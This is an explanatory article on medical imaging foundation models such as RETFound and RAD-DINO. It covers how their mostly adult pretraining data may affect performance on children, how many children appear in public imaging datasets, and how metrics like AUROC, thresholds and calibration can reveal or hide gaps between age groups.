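# How medical imaging foundation models pretrained mostly on adults perform on children and other under-represented patients

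## How imaging foundation models are trained, and how children's images differ

A medical imaging foundation model is a large neural network that developers train once on a broad collection of scans and other teams then adapt to many tasks, such as grading diabetic eye disease or finding pneumonia. Such models exist for chest X-rays, fundus photographs (colour photographs of the back of the eye) and optical coherence tomography (OCT), a scan that shows the layers of the retina in cross-section. They are attractive because expert labels are expensive, unlabelled scans are plentiful, and a network that has already learned from a large archive needs fewer labelled examples for each new task.

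Most people in those archives are adults. *Artificial intelligence in paediatric chest imaging* (Muringathuparambil, Maharaj and colleagues, 2026) describes children as a small minority in the major public chest X-ray collections. The patients who supplied most of the images used to train RETFound, a retinal model, had a mean age of 64.5. Whether this imbalance harms children depends on how the models learn and how much children's scans differ from adults'.

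### Pretraining

Training has two stages. In the first, pretraining, the network learns from images without diagnoses. It does this by self-supervision, which means solving puzzles that software makes from the images themselves, so no doctor has to supply the answers. Pretraining produces an encoder, the part of the model that turns an image into a list of numbers, called features. In the second stage, adaptation, the model learns from a much smaller set of labelled images how to link those features to a diagnosis.

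RETFound shows how the first stage works. Zhou, Chia and colleagues (2023), in *A foundation model for generalizable disease detection from retinal images*, built it as two separate models, one from 904,170 fundus photographs and one from 736,442 OCT scans. Both use the masked autoencoder, a method that He, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*, developed on everyday photographs. One round of training goes like this:

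1. Software takes a random crop of the scan, resizes it to 224 × 224 pixels and cuts it into 196 square patches, each 16 pixels wide.
2. It hides most of the patches at random. RETFound's developers hid 75% of each fundus photograph, which leaves 49 patches, and 85% of each OCT scan, which leaves about 29.
3. The encoder, a transformer network with 24 layers ("blocks"), receives only the visible patches, each tagged with its position, and converts each into 1,024 numbers.
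4. A smaller network of eight blocks, the decoder, receives those numbers together with a placeholder for every hidden patch, and outputs pixel values for the whole image.
5. The training algorithm compares the output with the original and adjusts the weights of both networks to shrink the difference.

He and colleagues measure the difference as a mean squared error over the hidden patches only:

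error = (1/n) Σ (rebuilt pixel − true pixel)²

where the sum runs over the n hidden pixel values. When they counted the visible patches as well, later accuracy fell by about half a percentage point. The amount hidden matters far more. Neighbouring pixels resemble each other, so a network can fill small gaps by extending lines and colours, and it learns little by doing so. With three quarters of the picture gone, it needs some representation of how the whole fits together. In He and colleagues' tests on ImageNet, a standard collection of everyday photographs, the choice of masking ratio moved the accuracy of a simple classifier on the encoder's features from 54.6% to 73.5%.

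Zhou and colleagues started RETFound from weights that the same method had produced on ImageNet, then trained it on retinal images for 800 passes through the data, which took two weeks on eight graphics processors. The trained model could reconstruct the optic nerve and the large vessels from a quarter of a photograph, which they take as a sign that it had learned retinal anatomy. They then discarded the decoder, because clinical tasks do not require reconstructing hidden patches.

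The model learned the anatomy in its training images. Kaiming He and colleagues warn that the method predicts content from the statistics of its training data and will reproduce that data's biases. The training error is averaged over images, so if one image in a hundred comes from a child, and the errors are of similar size, children's images have about a hundredth of the influence on the model's weights. That may still be enough if adult and child retinas have most of their features in common.

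In self-distillation, a network learns to predict an image's features rather than its pixels. In *Exploring scalable medical image encoders beyond text supervision*, Pérez-García, Sharma and colleagues (2024) used this method to build RAD-DINO, a chest X-ray encoder. One copy of the network, the "student", receives small crops of an X-ray and versions of it with patches hidden. A second copy, the "teacher", receives larger, unmasked views of the same X-ray, and training adjusts the student until its features match the teacher's. The algorithm sets the teacher's weights to a running average of the student's instead of training them directly. Pérez-García and colleagues started with DINOv2, a general-purpose encoder, and continued training it on 838,000 chest X-rays. They used larger crops and less blurring than usual because many findings show up as fine texture.

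A further family of models learns from text. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *BiomedCLIP*, collected 15 million figures and captions from 4.4 million scientific articles and trained an image encoder and a text encoder together. Contrastive training of this kind raises the similarity between an image's features and those of its own caption, and lowers its similarity to the other captions in the batch. For image i the quantity to minimise is

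−log [ exp(sᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ/τ) ]

where sᵢⱼ is the cosine similarity between image i and caption j, and τ is a constant that sets how sharply the captions compete. A matching term does the same for each caption.

The training task affects what the features contain. Radiologists write "No cardiopulmonary process" for healthy chests of every shape, so Pérez-García and colleagues argue that matching images to such reports may teach an encoder to ignore anatomical variation between people. To test this, they took about 60,000 X-rays without findings and trained a simple classifier on each encoder's features to sort patients into five age bands. It was right 72.3% of the time with RAD-DINO, 60.8% with BioViL-T (a model trained on X-rays paired with reports) and 56.5% with BiomedCLIP. The X-rays came from a largely adult collection, so the result does not show that RAD-DINO can tell a toddler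 from a teenager. It is also unclear which kind of encoder would work better for children. If the features include information about age, a classifier can interpret a large heart differently in an infant, but it can also use age as a shortcut.

### Adaptation

Adaptation attaches a classifier to the encoder. In the simplest case, the score for an image x is v · g(x), where g(x) is the list of features and v is a list of weights, one per feature. Linear probing trains only v. Full fine-tuning trains v and every weight in the encoder. Partial fine-tuning trains v and part of the encoder, usually its last block.

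Zero-shot use involves no training examples. With BiomedCLIP, a user writes a short sentence for each possible diagnosis, and the software picks the sentence whose features are closest to the image's. The term also applies to populations. A classifier trained on thousands of labelled images from adults and none from children is in zero-shot use when someone runs it on a child's image.

These options differ greatly in how much of the model they can change. *From Adults to Children* (Inácio, Proença and Neves, 2026) adapted RAD-DINO and other encoders to five chest X-ray labels, and is the source of the weight counts below.

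| Form of use | What training changes | Weights trained in RAD-DINO | Can it correct a weak encoder? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot use | Nothing | None | No |
| Linear probing | The classifier | About 3,800 | No |
| Partial fine-tuning | The classifier and the last block | About 7.1 million | In part |
| Full fine-tuning | Everything | About 86.6 million | Yes, given suitable labelled images |

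A linear probe can use only the information in the encoder's features. If an encoder gives the same features to a healthy infant and an infant with pneumonia, every v gives them the same score. But poor performance by a linear probe does not prove that the information is missing, because the encoder may hold it in a form that a weighted sum cannot extract. For example, He and colleagues raised accuracy on ImageNet from 73.5% to 81.0% by unfreezing a single block of the encoder.

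Fine-tuning can improve a model's features, but it can also make them worse for people unlike those in the labelled data. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, compared full fine-tuning with linear probing on ten benchmarks of ordinary images. Full fine-tuning had higher average accuracy on test images that resembled the training data (85% versus 83%), but lower accuracy on those that did not (59% versus 66%).

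The explanation comes from a simplified linear network. If X is the matrix whose rows are the training images, the update to the encoder contains X as a factor. The update is therefore zero for any direction u with Xu = 0, meaning any component that no training image has. Fine-tuning changes the features of images like those in the training set and leaves other features unchanged, while the classifier adjusts to the changed features. When an image comes from a group absent from the training set, the new classifier receives features that are partly unchanged. Training the classifier alone first, then the whole network, avoided most of the damage, with accuracy on unfamiliar images 10 percentage points higher than with fine-tuning alone.

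The proof assumes that the pretrained features are good for both groups, which is in doubt for children. Kumar and colleagues note that this can happen when pretraining has covered both groups. Where the pretrained features were weaker, fine-tuning sometimes did better than linear probing even on unfamiliar images. We therefore can't tell from theory alone whether fine-tuning on adults will help or hurt performance on children, and Inácio and colleagues found cases of each. The safer way to correct a weak encoder for children is to fine-tune it on labelled images of children, but those are also scarce.

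The standard way to adapt RETFound is fine-tuning. Zhou and colleagues added a small neural network on top of the encoder, trained for 50 passes through the labelled data, and kept the version with the highest AUROC on a validation set. (AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen diseased case scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one; 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.) Training takes about 70 minutes per thousand images on one modest processor, so an ordinary hospital could do it. If all the validation patients are adults, the version kept is the one that performs best on adults.

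### Children's chests on X-ray

Radiologists judge heart size by the cardiothoracic ratio, the greatest width of the heart divided by the greatest inner width of the chest. *Radiological Cardiothoracic Ratio in Evidence-Based Medicine* gives a normal range of 0.42 to 0.50 and treats anything above 0.50 as abnormal. Young children's hearts are large relative to their chests, so a healthy infant's X-ray can look like that of an adult with heart disease.

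The thymus, an immune gland in front of the heart that shrinks during childhood, can also make a healthy child's chest X-ray look abnormal. According to *Upfront Thoracic Magnetic Resonance Imaging for the Evaluation of Thymic Lesions*, it can appear on an X-ray within a day of birth as a sail-shaped shadow beside the heart, and it rarely shows after the age of eight. *Intrathoracic tuberculous lymphadenopathy in children*, a guide to finding the swollen lymph nodes of tuberculosis, advises against treating the width of the mediastinum (the central region between the lungs) as a sign of disease in younger children. It recommends checking instead whether anything squeezes the airways, because a normal thymus is soft and does not compress them. If a classifier learned from adult images to treat a wide mediastinum as suspicious, that rule would not hold in infants.

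Children's images also differ because of how they are taken. Small children move and cannot hold a deep breath on request, and Muringathuparambil and colleagues list motion, rotation and shallow inspiration as common problems in paediatric films. Each can alter the same measurements that anatomy alters. A shallow breath changes the width of the chest, and *Changes in Cross-Sectional Area and Transverse Diameter of the Heart* mentions a paediatric textbook that describes a large change in the cardiothoracic ratio between breathing in and breathing out. *Comparative Evaluation of Feature Selection Strategies for ICU Mortality Prediction* notes that portable machines can also magnify the heart's outline in intensive-care films. Muringathuparambil and colleagues describe one case in which the general medical model MedGemma found a swallowed object on an upright film but missed it on a rotated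 film of the child lying down.

Body size has a less visible effect. Models take images of a fixed pixel size, so resizing removes the difference in scale between a baby and an adult but keeps the difference in proportions. If an adult's film is 42 cm across and a baby's is 21 cm, then after both are resized to 224 pixels, each 16-pixel patch covers 3 cm of the adult and 1.5 cm of the baby. Ribs, vessels and areas of infection then appear at sizes relative to the patch that may be rare in adult films.

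All this strongly affects the image. The network in *Predicting pediatric age from chest X-rays using deep learning* estimated children's ages with a correlation above 0.98 with their true ages, and it relied mainly on the spine, mediastinum, heart and great vessels. A disease classifier also needs several of these structures.

Children differ from adults in their diseases as well as their anatomy. When Inácio and colleagues matched an adult X-ray collection to a paediatric one from Vietnam, they had to drop chronic obstructive pulmonary disease because the children's labels didn't include an equivalent. They merged three childhood labels (pneumonia, broncho-pneumonia and pleuro-pneumonia) into one, and excluded other childhood diagnoses that the adult collection lacked. A classifier with only adult labels cannot output those diagnoses, however good its encoder is.

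### Children's retinas

The retinas of school-age children differ measurably from those of adults, but the differences are fairly small. *Age-Related Differences in Optical Coherence Tomography and Optical Coherence Tomography Angiography Parameters* (2025) compared 37 healthy children with 28 healthy adults, scanned with the same OCT protocols at St. Franziskus-Hospital in Münster. The macula, the central part of the retina, averaged 252 micrometres thick in the children and 270 in the adults. The nerve fibre layer around the optic nerve averaged about 96 micrometres in both groups. The difference in macular thickness is about one standard deviation, so many children fall within the adult range. On a scan 2 mm deep and resized to 256 pixels, that difference is two or three pixels.

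Children's eyes also vary with age. Haffane, Boschi and colleagues (2025), in *Shaping OCT Norms in Children*, measured 137 healthy children aged 3 to 17 and found that the centre of the macula thickens with age while the nerve fibre layer thins on the side nearest the temple. The measurements also varied with refraction (how short- or long-sighted the eye is) and ethnicity. The Münster doctors found no significant difference in macular thickness between their younger and older children, but with groups of 23 and 14 they could easily have missed a modest one. They did find a denser network of small blood vessels in the maculas of the younger group.

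Commercial OCT machines automatically compare an adult's measurements with a database of healthy eyes. The Münster team write that no such age-appropriate database exists for children, so doctors use adult values and risk mistaking normal development for disease, or overlooking disease. Haffane and colleagues built their reference values to help fill this gap. RETFound does not use a normative database, but a doctor who judges a child's scan by adult norms may add a wrong label to the data used to train or test the model.

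The blood vessels of the retina grow outwards from the optic nerve during pregnancy and reach the edges only around the time of a full-term birth, so a premature baby's outer retina may have no vessels yet. Clinicians screening for retinopathy of prematurity (ROP), a disease of this developing retina that can cause blindness, look for an abnormal line or ridge where the vessels stop, and for swollen, twisting vessels nearer the centre. No healthy adult retina has that growing edge, so an encoder trained on adults has had little chance to learn what it looks like.

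Newborns' retinas are also often photographed with a different kind of camera. A conventional fundus camera stands on a table, needs a patient who can sit still and look at a target, and typically captures about 45 degrees of the retina. Newborn screening often uses a handheld camera that touches the baby's eye and captures around 130 degrees. After resizing, each patch of the newborn's image covers almost three times as much retina in each direction. The lighting and colour also differ. Zhou and colleagues name only tabletop devices as sources of RETFound's training images. Infant OCT also uses handheld scanners, which work while the baby is awake.

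### How scarcity could do harm

These differences suggest three ways a shortage of children in the training data could cause errors. All three are hypotheses, and a given model might have one of these problems, several or none.

An encoder pretrained mostly on adults may lack the features needed for children's images. The most plausible example is the growing edge of a premature baby's retina, because adult images contain nothing like it. If so, even a linear probe trained on many labelled images of children should do poorly, while including more children in pretraining should help. However, it is also reasonable to think that an encoder might learn a good deal about children from images of adults, since even everyday photographs seem to help with retinal images. Zhou and colleagues credit such photographs with teaching a network to detect lines, curves and edges, which help it to outline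 abnormal areas in the eye.

A model may perform poorly on children because of its classifier, even if its encoder is adequate. The encoder's features could distinguish a large thymus from a tumour, but a classifier trained only on adults would not have learned to use that difference. Classifiers also learn whatever separates sick people from healthy ones in their training data, which among adults is often age. Zhou and colleagues tested this with heart attacks and found that when the healthy comparison group was on average 5.3 years younger than the patients, age alone predicted the outcome with an AUROC of 0.63, better than two of the image models they compared. If the classifier is the problem, retraining it on labelled images of children should recover most of the lost performance without any change to the encoder.

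The last possibility is that the operating threshold, the score above which a model reports disease, is wrong for children. For example, a pneumonia model might have a threshold of 0.5 that correctly separates healthy adults from sick ones. Healthy children might score between 0.4 and 0.7 because of their wide central shadow, and children with pneumonia between 0.75 and 0.95. The model would rank every sick child above every healthy one, so its AUROC in children would be a perfect 1. But if the healthy children's scores were evenly spread, it would report disease in two-thirds of them. A higher threshold for children would eliminate these false positives, but a study that published only AUROC would not reveal the problem.

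A drop in performance from adults to children is not enough to identify which of these causes is responsible, and it may have nothing to do with childhood. Inácio and colleagues acknowledge that their adults and children come mainly from different collections, so they cannot separate the effect of age from that of how the images were made. Performance can also drop substantially between two groups of adults. When Zhou and colleagues moved RETFound's stroke predictor from patients at a London eye hospital to volunteers in the UK Biobank, a research cohort with different ages, ethnic backgrounds and cameras, its AUROC fell by 0.16 on fundus photographs and by 0.19 on OCT.

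## Who is in the training data

The broadest count of children in medical imaging data covers publicly downloadable datasets. Stanley Hua of the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto and colleagues published it in *Nature Health* in April 2026. The radiology news site AuntMinnie reports the main figures in *Children ‘almost invisible’ in public imaging datasets*. The team reviewed 203 datasets, a third of which had no information on patients' ages. In the 135 with usable ages, 6,026 of 512,608 patients, or about 1.2%, were children. Only five datasets consisted entirely of children.

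### How the reviewers counted

*Lack of children in public medical imaging data* (Erdman, Heller and colleagues, 2025), an earlier preprint by the same team, explains the method and covers 180 datasets. The team started with 46 papers from the 2023 and 2024 meetings of Medical Imaging with Deep Learning, a machine learning conference, to find out where researchers get their scans. Thirty-seven of the papers used public data, and one applied its work directly to children.

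The team then searched 59 competitions, three benchmarks, the 30 most-cited datasets on a website that ranks them, and large repositories such as the Cancer Imaging Archive and UK Biobank. They kept datasets of X-rays, CT, MRI, ultrasound and retinal images that people could download without asking the owner for permission, and left out those that only reissued older data.

For each dataset, the researchers first looked for a file listing every patient's age. If there was none, they looked for age bands, then for summary statistics in the accompanying paper, and finally for any statement that the patients were adults. They recorded datasets with none of these as "not documented". They counted anyone aged 17 or under as a child. *Are children present in the public medical imaging datasets supporting AI development?*, a poster by Hua, Heller and colleagues that gives the later figures, lists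 the same four sources and five ways of recording age.

The missing ages are a weakness because they affect many of the datasets researchers use most. The preprint excluded 63% of highly cited datasets and 83% of benchmark datasets for this reason. If those datasets include proportionally more children, the true share is above 1.2%, though Erdman and colleagues think they probably include few. The permission rule also excluded most of the childhood cancer datasets in the Cancer Imaging Archive, because access to children's scans is more tightly controlled. The review therefore covers only freely available scans, and hospitals hold many more scans of children.

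Cancer datasets might also have skewed the count, since they made up more than half of the preprint's total and most cancer patients are old. But when Erdman and colleagues removed all 95 cancer datasets, the share of children rose only from 0.9% to 1.1%.

### Adult images for every child's image

The shortage varies widely by type of scan. The published ratios below come from AuntMinnie, except the ultrasound ratio, which comes from *Was This AI Tool Tested in Children?* (2026), an article by Cincinnati Children's, the hospital where one of the review's lead researchers works. The only figure for fundus photographs comes from the preprint.

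| Type of scan | Adult images per child's image, published review (2026) | Same ratio, preprint (2025) | Largest source of children's images in the preprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultrasound | 6 | 6 | EchoNet-Peds (100%) |
| X-ray | 128 | 47 | RSNA Pediatric Bone Age (70%) |
| MRI | 298 | 295 | BONBID-HIE (77%) |
| CT | 317 | 302 | LoDoPaB-CT (72%) |
| Fundus photograph | – | 2,456 | CHASE DB1 (100%) |

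In every row, a single dataset supplies most or all of the children's images, so adding or removing one dataset can change the ratio substantially. The X-ray ratio rose from 47 to 128 between the two versions, probably because the later version dropped the bone age collection, a set of hand X-rays from a 2017 competition to estimate how mature a child's skeleton is. Without those images, the preprint's ratio would have been 47 ÷ 0.3, or about 157 to 1, and the datasets added later could account for the difference between 157 and 128. The number of child-only datasets also fell from six to five. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) notes in a description of the collection that it does not provide children's chronological ages, which would be a reason to drop it. This explanation is an inference from the numbers, and the team may have had another reason. For chest models, the higher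 ratio is more informative because a model can't learn to read chest X-rays from images of hands.

Children's 1.2% share of public datasets is less than a third of their share of actual imaging, which was about 4% of examinations across seven US health systems in 2016. Children are about 22% of the US population, but they need fewer scans than adults, so their share of imaging is a better comparison.

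The comparison is rough, partly because the 4% counts examinations and the 1.2% counts patients. If sick adults have more repeat scans than children do, children's share of patients is above 4% and the shortfall is larger. The 4% also combines all types of scan. Doctors avoid exposing children to radiation and give them relatively more ultrasound, while older adults have CT and MRI scans to look for cancer. Some of the 317-to-1 ratio for CT is therefore due to good medical practice. Lauren Erdman, the review's corresponding author, told Cincinnati Children's that the smaller number of children scanned can't explain the whole disparity.

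These counts are good evidence that children are scarce in public data, but they don't measure whether a model trained on that data performs worse on children. The absolute number of children may matter more than their share. For example, 1% of 800,000 X-rays is 8,000 images, about the size of the largest public collection of children's chest X-rays. For evidence of harm, Hua's team had to run a separate test of adult-trained enlarged-heart detectors on healthy children.

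Erdman and colleagues also suggest that the lack of data helps explain why so few approved AI devices are labelled for children. That is plausible, but small markets and stricter consent rules for research on children could cause the shortages of both data and devices.

The scarcity of children's images directly makes testing harder. For the heart test, the team used what AuntMinnie describes as the only large public dataset of children's chest X-rays. It comes from one hospital in Vietnam and includes no patients older than ten.

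### How patients' ages get lost

Foundation models need more images than most single datasets contain, so developers merge many datasets into one. Others then download the merged version instead of the originals. Erdman and colleagues call this repackaging and found it in 16 of their 180 datasets. Eight of the 16 drew on sources that included patients' ages, but all eight left the ages out.

Patients' ages can be lost when datasets are merged. A typical dataset is a folder of images with a spreadsheet that lists each image's diagnosis and the patient's age and sex. To merge several datasets, someone converts the images to a common format, renames the files and writes a new spreadsheet. The simplest new spreadsheet includes only the columns that every source has and the task requires, so it omits age if one source lacks it and the task is to outline tumours. Anyone who later wants the ages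 has to match each renamed file to its original.

MedSAM is a foundation model that outlines organs and tumours on scans. Its developers combined 26 public datasets into nearly 1.6 million pairs of an image and the outline of a structure in it, but the combined data doesn't include the patients' ages. Erdman and colleagues checked the original datasets and found children in three of them. They estimate that 14 of the 8,508 patients, or 0.16%, were children.

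Without the patients' ages, a developer can't give children extra weight in training or test the model on them separately. Even if the ages were restored, 14 children would be too few to test on. If a model failed on one of the 14, the 95% confidence interval for its failure rate would run from 0.2% to 34%.

Repackaging can also hide the fact that a dataset consists of images of children. *A survey of the impact of self-supervised pretraining for diagnostic tasks* covers ChestMNIST and PneumoniaMNIST, two datasets from a popular collection of repackaged medical images. Neither name indicates the patients' ages, but the survey lists ChestMNIST as identical to ChestX-ray14, a mostly adult collection, and PneumoniaMNIST as X-rays of children.

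Unknowingly mixing images of children and adults can make a model look much better than it is. RSNA's *Batch x-ray* describes a dataset in which every pneumonia image came from a child and every normal image from an adult. A classifier could do very well on it by telling children from adults, without learning anything about pneumonia. Researchers built this dataset to study such errors, but anyone merging files without ages could create a similar one by accident.

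### Ages in the main chest X-ray collections

A few large public collections dominate research on chest X-rays. *Resolution scaling governs DINOv3 transfer performance in chest radiograph classification* (Tayebi Arasteh, Shaigan and colleagues, 2025) compares general-purpose encoders on six of them and reports the patients' ages. The image counts below include only the frontal views used in that study.

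| Collection | Country | Images | Mean age in years (standard deviation) | Youngest and oldest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | US | 215,187 | Not available | Not available |
| CheXpert | US | 157,865 | 60 (18) | 18 and 90 |
| ChestX-ray14 | US | 112,120 | 46 (17) | 1 and 95 |
| PadChest | Spain | 110,525 | 56 (21) | Under 6 months and 105 |
| VinDr-CXR | Vietnam | 18,000 | 54 (18) | 2 and 90 |
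| PediCXR | Vietnam | 9,125 | 4 (3) | Under 6 months and 10 |

Hua's team used PediCXR, the children's collection also known as VinDr-PCXR, for testing. PediCXR would supply about 1.5% of the images if a developer pooled all six collections.

Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues class the other five datasets as adult, but ChestX-ray14, PadChest and VinDr-CXR all include children, so a model pretrained on them is not strictly adult-only. An age range does not show how many children a dataset includes, since a single baby can bring the minimum down to zero. Erdman and colleagues plotted the ages and found that the children in PadChest and ChestX-ray14 are mostly older, with almost no infants. Older children's chests look the most like adults'. The large hearts and thymus shadows seen in infants are therefore even rarer in these two datasets than children are.

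The age data are incomplete. In VinDr-CXR, ages are missing for 13,772 of the 18,000 images, so its mean age and age range are based on less than a quarter of the collection. The comparison gives no ages for MIMIC-CXR, which would make up more than a third of the pool.

### RETFound's patients

Some foundation models, such as RETFound, are trained mainly on private hospital archives rather than public datasets. Zhou and colleagues took 815,468 of RETFound's fundus photographs (90%) and 627,133 of its OCT scans (85%) from Moorfields Eye Hospital in London. The other 88,702 photographs came from EyePACS, a public collection, and the other 109,309 OCT scans came from a second public dataset.

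The Moorfields images are the complete eye-imaging records of 37,401 people with diabetes who attended between 2000 and 2022. They average about 39 images per person, so the collection of 1.6 million images includes far fewer people than images. Patients who came back year after year also had more influence on the model than those who came once.

The 37,401 patients had a mean age of 64.5 years and a standard deviation of 13.3, so an 18-year-old would be 3.5 standard deviations below the mean. If ages followed a bell curve, about nine patients would be under 18. The real number could well be higher, since type 1 diabetes often starts in childhood and real age distributions rarely have such thin tails, but children must still be a very small minority. Premature newborns are probably absent, because a hospital has no reason to photograph them for diabetic eye disease.

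Zhou and colleagues list the cameras for the two public sources but not the patients' ages. They report that 14.9% of the Moorfields patients were Indian, 13.7% British, 5.2% Caribbean and 3.9% African, but the ethnicity of the remaining 62% was "other" or not stated, so it is hard to tell whether a particular group was well represented.

Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that most of the data came from the UK and suggest adding images from around the world. Researchers have since pretrained models on cohorts from Moorfields and Shanghai to study how much the choice of patients matters.

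### Global RETFound

The planned successor to RETFound is meant to fix the geographical imbalance. *Building the world's first truly global medical foundation model* (Tham, Goh and colleagues, 2025) describes a model pretrained on more than 100 million fundus photographs from over 100 countries. When the paper was written, more than 100 research groups in over 65 countries had joined. The model was still in development in May 2026. *Gathering retinal scans from afar* (Eye on Optics, 2026) describes a test in Rwanda of a portable processor that could help poorer centres take part.

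Not all of the 100 million images will be photographs of real eyes. Research groups can contribute in two ways:

1. A hospital with enough computing power trains an image generator on its own photographs. It sends the generator's weights and summary statistics about its patients to a central team, which uses them to produce synthetic photographs. The originals never leave the hospital.
2. A hospital without the equipment or expertise sends anonymised photographs to a secure server. The central team trains the generator there, and can use both the real and the synthetic images for pretraining.

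The plan has no stated target for including children. Tham and colleagues promise diversity in ethnicity, geography, cameras and "demographics", but do not mention children or give an age range. The gaps they want to close are in Southeast and Central Asia, Latin America, Africa and the Middle East. They plan to test the model mostly on adult diseases, including glaucoma, age-related macular degeneration and cardiovascular disease, and do not list ROP. The launch announcement, Moorfields Eye Hospital's *Quest to build the first medical AI foundation model*, does not mention children either.

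The project is so big that it will probably include some children anyway. Even if only 0.1% of the images were of children, that would be 100,000 photographs. But the synthetic images won't correct a shortage by default, because the central team plans to match them to the mix of patients at each hospital, so a hospital with few photographs of children would contribute few synthetic ones. The team could generate more, since hospitals can label their photographs with demographic details when they train the generator, and Tham and colleagues cite earlier studies in which synthetic images of this kind improved results for under-represented groups. To do that for children, the hospitals would need to have recorded their patients' ages, and the generator would need enough real photographs of children to learn from.

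## How a performance gap between patient groups is measured

To find out whether a model performs worse on children, researchers run it on images of adults and children whose diagnoses they already know, and compare the results. The size of the gap depends on the measure they choose and on differences between the groups other than age.

### An invented example

A made-up classifier for enlarged hearts shows how the measures can disagree. Its score is the heart-to-chest ratio, and in every group the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.04. The averages below are invented, but they reflect the fact that young children's hearts are large relative to their chests.

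| Group | Average score, healthy | Average score, diseased |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Young children | 0.52 | 0.62 |

Diseased patients score 0.10 higher on average than healthy ones in both groups, so the score separates diseased from healthy patients equally well in each. The groups differ only in that the children's scores are all 0.07 higher.

### AUROC and the transfer gap

To calculate AUROC, software pairs every diseased patient with every healthy one and finds the share of pairs in which the diseased patient has the higher score. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, write this as

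AUROC = (1 / N₁N₀) Σᵢ Σⱼ I(sᵢ > sⱼ)

where N₁ and N₀ are the numbers of diseased and healthy patients, sᵢ and sⱼ are their scores, and I is 1 when the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. For two bell curves of equal width the formula reduces to Φ(d / σ√2), where d is the distance between the averages, σ is the standard deviation and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. In the invented example that is Φ(0.10 / 0.057), or about 0.96, for adults and children alike.

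AUROC depends only on the order of a model's scores. Van Calster and colleagues illustrate this with ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is cancerous. If someone divided all its probabilities by 100, doctors following it would advise even women at very high risk against major surgery, but its AUROC would still be 0.91.

The transfer gap compares the two groups. Inácio and colleagues define it for a model adapted only on adults' images:

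transfer gap = AUROC in adults − AUROC in children

In the invented example the gap is zero.

A model can have a small gap and still work poorly for children. A model with an AUROC of 0.62 in adults and 0.60 in children has a gap of only 0.02, but it is barely better than guessing in either group. Another model with 0.92 in adults and 0.80 in children has a gap of 0.12 but is far more useful for children. Inácio and colleagues therefore report the children's AUROC alongside the gap.

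The gap can also shrink because adults' results get worse, which harms adults without helping children. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, call this "levelling down" and argue that many methods for making models fairer cause it because they reward only equality between groups. They propose setting a minimum acceptable rate for every group instead, which for imaging might be a sensitivity of at least 85% in each age band.

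### Thresholds and calibration

In practice a doctor needs a decision, so someone has to choose an operating threshold. Two error measures then apply:

sensitivity = true positives / all diseased patients

false-positive rate = false positives / all healthy patients

The invented classifier gives these results:

| Group | Threshold | Sensitivity | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 0.50 | 89% | 11% |
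| Young children | 0.50 | 99.9% | 69% |
| Young children | 0.57 | 89% | 11% |

With the adult threshold, the classifier wrongly reports disease in more than two-thirds of healthy children, even though its AUROC is the same in both groups. Using a threshold of 0.57 for children gives them the same rates as adults without retraining.

Some tests, such as the one Erdman and colleagues ran on enlarged-heart detectors, include only healthy children. These tests can measure the false-positive rate but not sensitivity or AUROC. They can't show whether a model needs a new threshold or can't separate sick children from healthy ones at all.

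Researchers often choose the threshold that maximises the Youden index, which is sensitivity minus the false-positive rate. In the invented example that is 0.50 for adults and 0.57 for children. Van Calster and colleagues object that the index treats a missed disease and a false alarm as equally harmful, which is rarely true in medicine. They recommend setting the threshold according to the consequences of each error, and reporting net benefit:

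net benefit = (true positives − w × false positives) / all patients

where w is the harm of a false positive relative to the benefit of a true positive. With ADNEX, doctors often accept up to nine unnecessary major operations for each cancer found, which makes w one-ninth. If 20% of the invented children were diseased and the same weight applied, net benefit would be 0.14 at the adult threshold and 0.17 at the children's. Reporting disease in every child would score 0.11, so the adult threshold is only slightly better than having no classifier. The appropriate weight may also differ by age, since a false alarm in a child can lead to a CT scan and unnecessary radiation.

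Many models output a probability rather than a ratio. A model is calibrated if its probabilities match what happens: among patients to whom it gives a 20% chance of disease, one in five has the disease. A simple check is the observed-to-expected ratio:

O:E = number of diseased patients / sum of the predicted probabilities

Van Calster and colleagues' test data contained 23% more cancers than ADNEX predicted (an observed-to-predicted ratio of 1.23). When they corrected its probabilities, its AUROC did not change, but at the same 10% threshold its sensitivity rose from 95.4% to 98.4% and its false-positive rate rose from 35.7% to 58.5%. Reporting only AUROC would hide both the miscalibration and the effect of correcting it.

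The same problem can affect one age group and not another. If half the invented patients in each group were diseased, using the adults' data to convert ratios into probabilities would give a child with a ratio of 0.52, the average for healthy children, a 78% probability of disease. The correct probability would be 4%. To find such errors, Van Calster and colleagues suggest plotting predicted against observed risk separately for each group, as they did for women before and after menopause. A single plot for everyone can hide these errors when overestimates in one group cancel underestimates in another.

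### Average precision and rare diseases

Precision is the share of positive results that are correct. It depends on how common the disease is:

precision = sπ / (sπ + f(1 − π))

where s is sensitivity, f is the false-positive rate and π is prevalence, the share of patients who have the disease. Consider the invented classifier in adults at a threshold of 0.50. If 20% of them are diseased, 68% of its positive results are correct. If 2% are diseased, only 15% are correct, because there are many more healthy people to produce false alarms. The classifier has not changed.

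Average precision summarises precision over all thresholds. Software lowers the threshold one patient at a time and computes

average precision = Σₖ (Rₖ − Rₖ₋₁) Pₖ

where Rₖ and Pₖ are the sensitivity and precision after step k. For the invented classifier it is about 0.89 at a prevalence of 20% and 0.58 at 2%, while AUROC stays at 0.96. A useless classifier has an average precision equal to the prevalence, so even the baseline differs between groups. If tuberculosis is rarer among the children in a test than among the adults, average precision will probably be lower for children even if the model is just as good at finding it.

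McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, show where the difference comes from. (AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, is the quantity that average precision estimates.) Set the threshold t at the score of each diseased patient in turn and take the average, E:

AUROC = 1 − E[FPR(t)]

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − π) E[FPR(t) / share of all patients scoring above t]

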